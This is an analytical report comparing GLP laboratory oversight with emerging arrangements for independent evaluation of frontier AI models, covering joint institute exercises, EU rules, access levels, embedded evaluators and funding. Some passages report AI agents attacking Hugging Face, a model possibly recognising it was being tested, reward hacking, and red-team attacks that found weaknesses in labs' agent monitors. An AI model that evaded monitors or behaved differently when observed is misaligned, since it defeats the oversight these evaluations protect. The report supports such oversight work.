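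They began with a shared baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and Bash commands. Each institute then changed different settings while keeping the rest constant. (The tests of new prompts were an exception and used a temperature of 1.0 throughout.)

| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
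| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse above 0.85; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Two alternatives | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5 to 62.0 and 62.8 per cent, and Model F from 56.5 to 55.6 and 50.8; the main statistical analysis found no significant effect |
| Tools | Removing Python or Bash | A slight fall; the models found other ways to run their commands but used many more tokens |
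| Attempts | Up to ten for each task | Uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five |

The choice of tasks affected the results far more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the InterCode tasks and about 10 per cent of the Cybench tasks.

The temperature result shows how easily two tests can differ unintentionally. Model F ran with two other settings that also limit how varied its output can be, and Model E did not. An evaluator who reported only the temperature would have left out the probable reason the models reacted differently.

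The result for tokens probably applies only to models of that generation. Model E used up its token allowance on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench tasks, but it was repeating itself without making progress, and doubling the allowance did not help. Newer models did better with larger budgets in AISI's later tests.

Some failures were the testers' fault. Both models failed InterCode's task 7 on all ten attempts. One model could not download a file that the institutes could open in an ordinary browser. The instructions for task 79 referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's.

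### The cyber strand as a GLP multi-site study

The cyber strand could have been a multi-site study with six sites. AISI, as the leader, would have been the test facility. Australia and the AI Office would have been test sites for running the models, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea would have been test sites for analysis.

| Element | GLP version | What the exercise had |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | One plan, signed before the first run | A shared baseline and an agreed list of settings to change |
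| Study director | One named person at AISI | A lead institute |
| Principal investigators | Five, one for each test site | A list of 70 contributors to both strands, without their roles |
| Lead QA | AISI staff who took no part in the study, with a statement from each site | The participants' own checks of the transcripts |
| Transfer of logs | A record of who sent which logs to whom | Common software that recorded the runs in the same form |
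| Final report | One report, signed by the director | One joint report, unsigned |

The exercise therefore already had the things that made cooperation possible, and mostly lacked the things that make somebody answerable for the result.

A GLP plan would have set a rule for faulty tasks before anybody saw the scores. Seah and colleagues instead suggest at the end that evaluators consider leaving such tasks out. They also note that Model F has no results on Cybench at 5 million tokens. Under GLP, the study director would have had to record the missing runs and assess whether they affected the conclusion about token limits.

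Writing the plan would have taken perhaps a few weeks, and the director would have had to sign each change to it. This could be a nuisance in an exercise whose main purpose was to learn about methods, because an evaluator who finds that a prompt doesn't work wants to try another the next day. The director could have allowed for this by dividing the work into a trial stage with few rules and a final stage under the signed plan.

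The director would have answered for runs in Australia and at the AI Office without seeing them, relying on the investigators' written assurances. Naming these six people would have taken little work. An outsider who wanted to know why Model F had no results at the higher limit would have had one person to ask. A government institute may dislike letting another country's official sign for its work, and this is probably a larger obstacle than the paperwork.

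An institute that sends a test log keeps the original, so a transfer cannot ruin the evidence as a van breakdown can when a field station ships its only sample of frozen wheat. The risk is that analysts use an incomplete set of logs or mix trial runs with final ones. Each site could have sent a list with its logs that gave the model version, the settings, the number of runs and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software could have produced most of this list automatically. Logs of successful attacks also need protection, since they may teach outsiders how to carry out the attacks.

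Quality assurance would have been the most expensive part. Each institute would have needed somebody who understood the tests but had not worked on them, and one inspection at each of the five test sites would have meant 25 deliveries of inspection reports. But QA staff who opened every task's files before the first run would have found the wrong file name in task 79 and that the test environment could not reach the file for task 7.

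QA staff also compare the final report with the raw data. The joint report's results chapter shows that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and that Model F was hardly affected, but its closing recommendations swap the two models. A reader who used only the recommendations would adjust the wrong model. A careful check of the text against the results would probably have caught this, and would have taken an afternoon.

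A written plan, a named director and an independent check of the report would have been worthwhile for an exercise of this kind. Full inspections at six sites would have been worthwhile only if a government meant to base a decision on the scores.

None of this would have shown whether the three institutes that ran the models would get the same scores. They ran baseline tests to check that their set-ups matched, but the report does not give the results by institute. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but not for differences between institutes. Because the institutes changed different settings, a fault in one institute's computers could be mistaken for the effect of a setting.

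A ring test would have fixed this. The baseline needed 2,380 runs (119 tasks, ten attempts at each, two models). If all three institutes had made the full set of 7,140 runs with identical settings and published the results side by side, readers could have seen how much the scores varied between institutes and judged whether the fall of five or six percentage points with a new prompt was larger than that variation.

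### The guidance of July 2026

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is for outside evaluators that use existing tests with automatic marking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks them to keep:

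- a statement, written before the test, of its purpose and of exactly what it measures;
- a record of each change to the prompts or settings, with the reason and the effect, including settings the evaluator tried and dropped;
- the temperature and related settings, the reasoning effort, the company whose servers ran the model, and whether safeguards were on;
- the version of the model and of the evaluation code, with the prompts and the marking rules;
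- full logs of the tested model and of any judge model, with labels that separate trial runs from final ones.

Several of these would have helped in the network's own exercises. Recording all the settings that control randomness would explain differences like the one between Models E and F. The network also wants evaluators to check a judge model against human marking on a representative sample, the same check that revealed the judge's errors in Japanese.

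The guidance also has a rule against choosing a method after seeing the result. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploring, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. Nobody should look at the last group while making adjustments. A GLP study plan serves much the same purpose by fixing the method in advance, but the network's rule lets evaluators experiment first.

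When evaluators compare models, the network wants them to mark all answers by the same rules. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. This is sensible for comparing models, but two institutes checking each other's work on one model also need identical prompts and settings.

Chance also limits such checks. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. If a second institute recorded 87 correct answers, the difference alone would not be a reason to suspect that either had made a mistake. The post also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and keep a large part of each test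 set private, so that developers cannot train on it. Institutes could still exchange private questions, and would have to do so to repeat a test.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explicitly excludes tests of agents, adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, among other topics. It therefore does not directly cover the third joint exercise or the hacking tests in which models reached real companies. The members intend to work on agents next.

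The network also does not ask evaluators to name one person who answers for the results, to have independent staff inspect the work, or to keep the logs for a set period. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published that February, the members had agreed that evaluators should use quality assurance even when resources are short. Their example was transcript analysis, which the people who ran the test can do themselves, whereas GLP would not allow those people to inspect their own work.

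### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings that August. Both companies relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's reasoning models, which refused far less often.

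Each company brought a different set of tests, rather than splitting one evaluation or repeating it, so neither set of findings confirms the other. A developer also knows its own models better than its rival's, and may have unintentionally written tests and prompts that suit its own. The companies could have checked for this by exchanging one test and running it on all six models. If the scores had matched, outsiders would have had more reason to trust the other results.

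A pesticide maker would not send its product to a competitor's laboratory. But a rival AI developer has the staff and computers for difficult tests, and does not need the other company's fees. It has a motive to find faults, but also a motive to hold back, because the two companies are testing each other's models at the same time.

Under GLP, a sponsor can guard against a tester's possible bias by agreeing on a study plan with the tester before the work starts and by auditing the laboratory. To do the same in this exercise, each company would have had to let its competitor audit its internal tests, which it may regard as trade secrets. Both companies also limited the exercise to already public models, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release them.

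## Laws, standards and pledges on outside evaluation of AI models

Governments and companies ran the joint exercises voluntarily, and most other outside evaluations of AI models have also been voluntary. Developers' safety policies leave the decision about outside evaluation to the developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also says outside assessment can complement a developer's internal teams "where appropriate".

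A pesticide maker cannot decide that GLP is inappropriate for a rat study. Some governments have begun to limit AI developers' discretion over outside evaluation in a similar way. Researchers have also proposed standards, and developers have made public promises.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

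Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. To qualify, evaluators must know the type of risk, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to keep commercial secrets.

There are two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

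GLP has no equivalent of the exception for failed searches. A sponsor that cannot find a GLP laboratory for a required study may ask the regulator to accept something else, but it cannot just record that it found none and go ahead without one. The exception is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. But it could also benefit a developer that offers evaluators unattractive terms, unless the European Commission looks closely at what counts as reasonable effort.

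The Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time but does not fully define them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also calls for evaluators to receive, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data, test sets and earlier results. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the chain of thought.

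Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Measure 7.4 of the Code requires this report to include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification if there were none. This submission is closer to a GLP package than a system card is, but the public does not automatically see the reports.

### Illinois, California and the White House accord

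Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them (section 10(a)(5), as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues). Section 10(d) requires them to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with section 10.

The audit duty is stricter than the duty to describe the use of third parties, which a developer could meet by describing very little use. But a compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, and it need not include a new test of any model. GLP quality assurance has a similar limit.

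Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern evaluators. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits.

Enrolment, the more modest idea, would let customers see who is in the business and give the state someone to contact, but a register alone would show little about the quality of the work. Certification with a legal benefit would give developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state would then have to supervise the certifiers closely, as GLP authorities supervise laboratories.

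On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face criticism and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord.

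### Three levels of access

A developer could satisfy a rule on outside evaluation by letting an evaluator type questions into a finished product for an afternoon. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues therefore tried to describe access more exactly. They separated what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have, then combined these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

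| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers before release; versions from during training; a helpful-only version; the chain of thought; a switch for the safety filters | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; probabilities of its answers; the filters' responses | The model's full internal calculations; more flexible retraining; direct access to the filters |
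| Information | Outline of the training data; system prompt; list and performance of safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of the internal tests; non-public settings and tool configurations | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; the data and thresholds behind the safeguards |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
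| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

At AL1 ("black-box" access), the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs. At AL2 ("grey-box") and AL3 ("white-box"), the evaluator sees progressively more of the model's inner workings.

The probabilities in AL2, for example, help an evaluator measure how often a model gives a rare answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask the question has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. The difference is important because a model that millions of people use will produce the answer many times.

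Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Someone who can read the probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts to a fixed period and recording what evaluators do.

The paper matches the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. The paper treats AL1 as the minimum a signatory must provide, and AL2 as clearly within reach for developers today. Nobody had tried AL3 on a closed model when the paper was written.

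This mapping is the authors' reading of the Code and does not bind the Commission. The Code grants access to less restricted versions for monitoring after release. The authors infer that evaluators should also have these versions before release, because the security risk is much the same. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

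Outside evaluations often fall short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The Code defines "best practice" as what model providers generally accept, so a developer might argue that a week is normal. The figure of 20 days makes that hard to argue, although it applies only to "most" evaluations.

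A drawback of a long evaluation is that the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the version on sale differs from the one tested. Evaluators would need either a frozen version or a short final test on the released one.

### The AEF-1 standard and the AI Assurance Levels

*AEF-1*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The current text is version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. Staff of METR and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models, helped write it. The standard requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It also recommends that they be told the system prompt, facts about the training, the developer's own results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can retrain the model, evaluators should be able to do so too.

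These conditions depend on the claim being tested, while the access levels are fixed bundles. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot answers questions about poisons could meet AEF-1 with fairly shallow access, but one claiming that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities would need much more.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an evaluation met the AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to a set of evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from visible signs because the contracts were not public. The standard also fitted some cases imperfectly, since it was written for third-party evaluations of developers' systems and the projects included joint exercises between governments. If evaluators signed their reports, they could also list which conditions they had met.

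*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors look beyond individual models and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, protects its models from theft and makes decisions about safety. The lead organisation, AVERI, promotes AI audits but does not plan to perform them. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

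The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on evaluators' conclusions. They differ from access levels, which describe what evaluators receive.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
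- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and it covers risks across the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach it soon. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, gives a target of one year and explains that such an audit should reveal negligence, selective reporting of results, and gaps between a company's policies and its behaviour.
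- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Ruling out deception is very difficult. Even a regulator with legal access to the records cannot assume they are genuine, as the additions to CCIC Huatongwei's archive showed. A GLP inspection aims to reveal roughly what AAL-2 would, and does not certify that there was no fraud.

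Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of an AI company can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. A GLP report has no expiry date because it describes a finished experiment on one batch, although a regulator may later decide that the science behind it is outdated.

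### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet cannot see how the developer supervises it. The developer might run thousands of copies internally with broad permissions and weak monitoring, and even a perfect test of the released version would not reveal this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore argue for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's.

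METR did this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

The next assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could not query the model that took part in the attack. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered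 much worse than a human researcher's.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but cannot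 veto publication. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

These terms are considerably better than those of the OpenAI contract for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which let the company block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. Readers now have some protection against undisclosed censorship, because METR can object publicly.

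METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its published protocols include sections on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, and "cool off" periods, which normally restrict people from moving between an evaluator and the company it has evaluated.

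| Evaluator | Host | Work | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | Three excluded categories of information |
| METR | OpenAI | Assesses alignment | Narrower scope than METR had proposed; access "agreed" with OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Works inside the company for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
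| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Uses its tools for reading a model's internal workings to monitor training and improve alignment | Few details published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a fairly well-defined job, which is to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Goodfire's job is different because it will also help fix what it finds. Under GLP, an organisation in that position would be treated as a consultant to the sponsor and would not be allowed to inspect its own improvements.

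Critics considered the pilot much less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluating team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that it had not met Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

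OpenAI's control over interviews is the most serious of these limits. Documents show what a company intended, but the people who run the systems know what happened. An evaluator who can speak only to selected staff may never talk to the engineer who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. The rule will matter little if OpenAI approves nearly every interview request, so Apollo and Transluce could usefully publish how many requests OpenAI refused.

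Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs answered that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks have larger teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures. The six will face the same volume of documents as an employee while also designing their own tests, so they will have to leave things out. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none.

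A bank also cannot send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement, though with some embarrassment.

The evaluators have nevertheless produced results quickly. On 22 October, METR published the findings of another three-week exercise, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

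Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend more than either company has announced. They want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a named senior employee at the developer who is formally accountable for responding. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. The public could hold the named employee to account for acting on the findings, but not for the validity of the evaluators' data.

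The paper concedes that embedded evaluators take up the developer's time and will come across secrets they were not looking for. A developer may also fear that they will uncover misconduct. That concern is a reason to have embedded evaluators, but it also explains why companies negotiate the terms so carefully.

### Who pays the evaluators

GLP leaves the sponsor to choose and pay the laboratory, and relies on a public authority to inspect it.

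Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose cutting the direct financial tie between AI companies and their assessors. Companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums with the fees large American companies pay their financial auditors.

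Their main cautionary example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research finding that such incentives biased financial audits in favour of management.

An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, approve evaluation methods and move assessors to other companies after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the initial funding.

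The plan has several weaknesses:

- **Access.** Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, depends on them for access. The authors recognise that assessors need sufficient access, but the fund cannot grant it.
- **Voluntary membership.** A company that stays out saves its contribution and avoids assessors that it did not choose. A compulsory levy would solve this, but would require a law.
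- **Industry influence.** The companies under assessment would found the fund, through their own industry body. Independent managers would reduce their influence, though a fund that needs new contributions each year may hesitate to offend its largest contributors.
- **Competition law.** Rivals that pool money and agree on common suppliers may run into antitrust rules. Koivula and Tlaie raise this problem themselves and hope that an independent manager will help to address it.
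- **Rotation.** METR found some weaknesses at Anthropic only because its employee had learned how the company's systems worked. Moving evaluators every few years would discard some of this knowledge, and there are few organisations to rotate.
- **Uniform methods.** A single fund that approves methods could push every assessor towards the same tests.

The basis for calculating contributions would also need revising. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a percentage of capital spending might fall mainly on the companies that own the data centres. Capital spending has also grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A contribution of 0.05 per cent would come to about $360 million a year if all of that counted as spending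 on general-purpose AI. A fund that size probably could not find enough qualified evaluators to hire.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

The fund and GLP's inspections address different problems. A fund alone would reduce evaluators' temptation to please a developer, but nobody would check whether they kept proper records or did competent work. Inspections would catch poor records and some dishonesty, but would not stop a developer from hiring the honest evaluator with the least demanding tests. The two could be combined, with the fund refusing to pay evaluators that fail an inspection.

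### Who can inspect, and who can reject

Under GLP, public authorities can inspect a laboratory and reject its studies. The rules for AI evaluation grant these powers less consistently.

| | GLP | EU AI Act and Code | White House accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the evaluator | The national monitoring authority | No dedicated body | Nobody, by legal right | Nobody outside the arrangement |
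| Who can see records despite a confidentiality clause | The monitoring authority | The Commission, which can demand documents from the developer | Nobody, by legal right | METR, apart from the excluded categories |
| Who can reject the results | The regulator that receives the study | The Commission, when it judges whether the developer complies | Nobody, by legal right | Nobody formally; METR can publish its disagreement |

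The European Commission has the strongest powers on the AI side. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

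But these powers concern the developer. The Commission could disregard an evaluator's report if the evaluator lost its test logs or invented results, yet the Act has no programme for inspecting evaluators. Asking the developer for the test records may not help either, because when OpenAI grants an evaluator "zero-data retention", the evaluator may be the only one that has them.

Regulators share GLP inspection results with one another. No comparable system would require the Commission to tell Illinois that it had found an evaluator's work unreliable, even though the same organisation might be auditing a developer there.

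Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to GLP, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would give final approval to its standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Losing accreditation would resemble what happened to Mid-Link and SDWH, whose data the FDA now refuses. It would hurt an evaluator only if laws or customers required accredited auditors, so the proposal depends on rules like the one in Illinois.

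An inspector of evaluators would also need access to material that belongs to the developers, some of which could be dangerous if leaked. A transcript of a cyber test, for example, may contain a working attack. GLP inspectors routinely handle secret formulas, but a leaked formula mostly harms one company. A body that inspects evaluators would therefore need much stricter security than a typical GLP authority. It would also need staff who can judge a test that may be only a few months old.

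### Oversight while the methods are still changing

One argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to evaluate a frontier model properly. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research could not tell whether Astra behaved well or had noticed it was being tested, and government institutes got different results from similar exercises. A law that prescribed today's tests might require companies to keep running them long after they had stopped measuring anything useful. Developers could train models to pass the tests, and the public could not then rely on the resulting certificates as evidence.

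Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or lag behind the industry. Documenting tests for inspectors also takes time that skilled evaluators could spend finding weaknesses, and the six METR employees at Anthropic already have more to read than they can manage.

Koivula and Tlaie want trusted institutions in place before AI has a disaster equivalent to the boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. After that explosion, local businessmen founded an inspection association that became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that still inspects cars and machinery in Germany. The United States was slower to act in toxicology, and introduced GLP only after IBT's invalid studies had supported products on the market.

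Brundage and colleagues add that developers can now influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Waiting for better methods would leave these decisions with the companies being tested. The pilots also suggest that immature methods can be useful, since METR's employee found weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks without an agreed standard.

Much of the disagreement disappears if oversight covers records and responsibilities but leaves the choice of test open, a separation GLP already makes. A law could require an evaluator to write down its plan, keep its logs, report changes and name someone responsible, even if it invented a new test every month. These duties would not become obsolete as models improved. Meeting them would not show whether the test was any good, so a regulator would still need experts to judge the results.

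Evaluators who test AI models without the developer's permission may risk a lawsuit for probing a product in ways its terms forbid. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop whose participants also called for safe harbours, along with more standardised evaluation. GLP does not need a safe harbour because the sponsor commissions the laboratory.

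### GLP as a model for AI evaluation

The proposals draw on many industries, but GLP is not a prominent source. Koivula and Tlaie draw on boiler inspection and financial auditing, and Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight board like the one for accountants. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production, food hygiene, and food and drug manufacturing, but do not list the inspection of safety laboratories.

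*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) comes somewhat closer to GLP by citing the FDA's guidance on validating analytical procedures, which explains how a company shows that a measurement method is accurate and precise enough for its purpose. Like GLP, that guidance is used in drug regulation, but it covers the quality of a method, not the duties of the people who use it.

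The choice of banks and nuclear plants as models probably reflects what is to be examined. Both are continuing operations, and an inspector wants to know whether the organisation is run safely today. A GLP study is a single experiment with a beginning and an end. Embedded evaluators who watch how a company controls its agents are therefore more like bank examiners. Irregular's set of hacking challenges is much more like a study at a contract laboratory, so GLP would suit it better.
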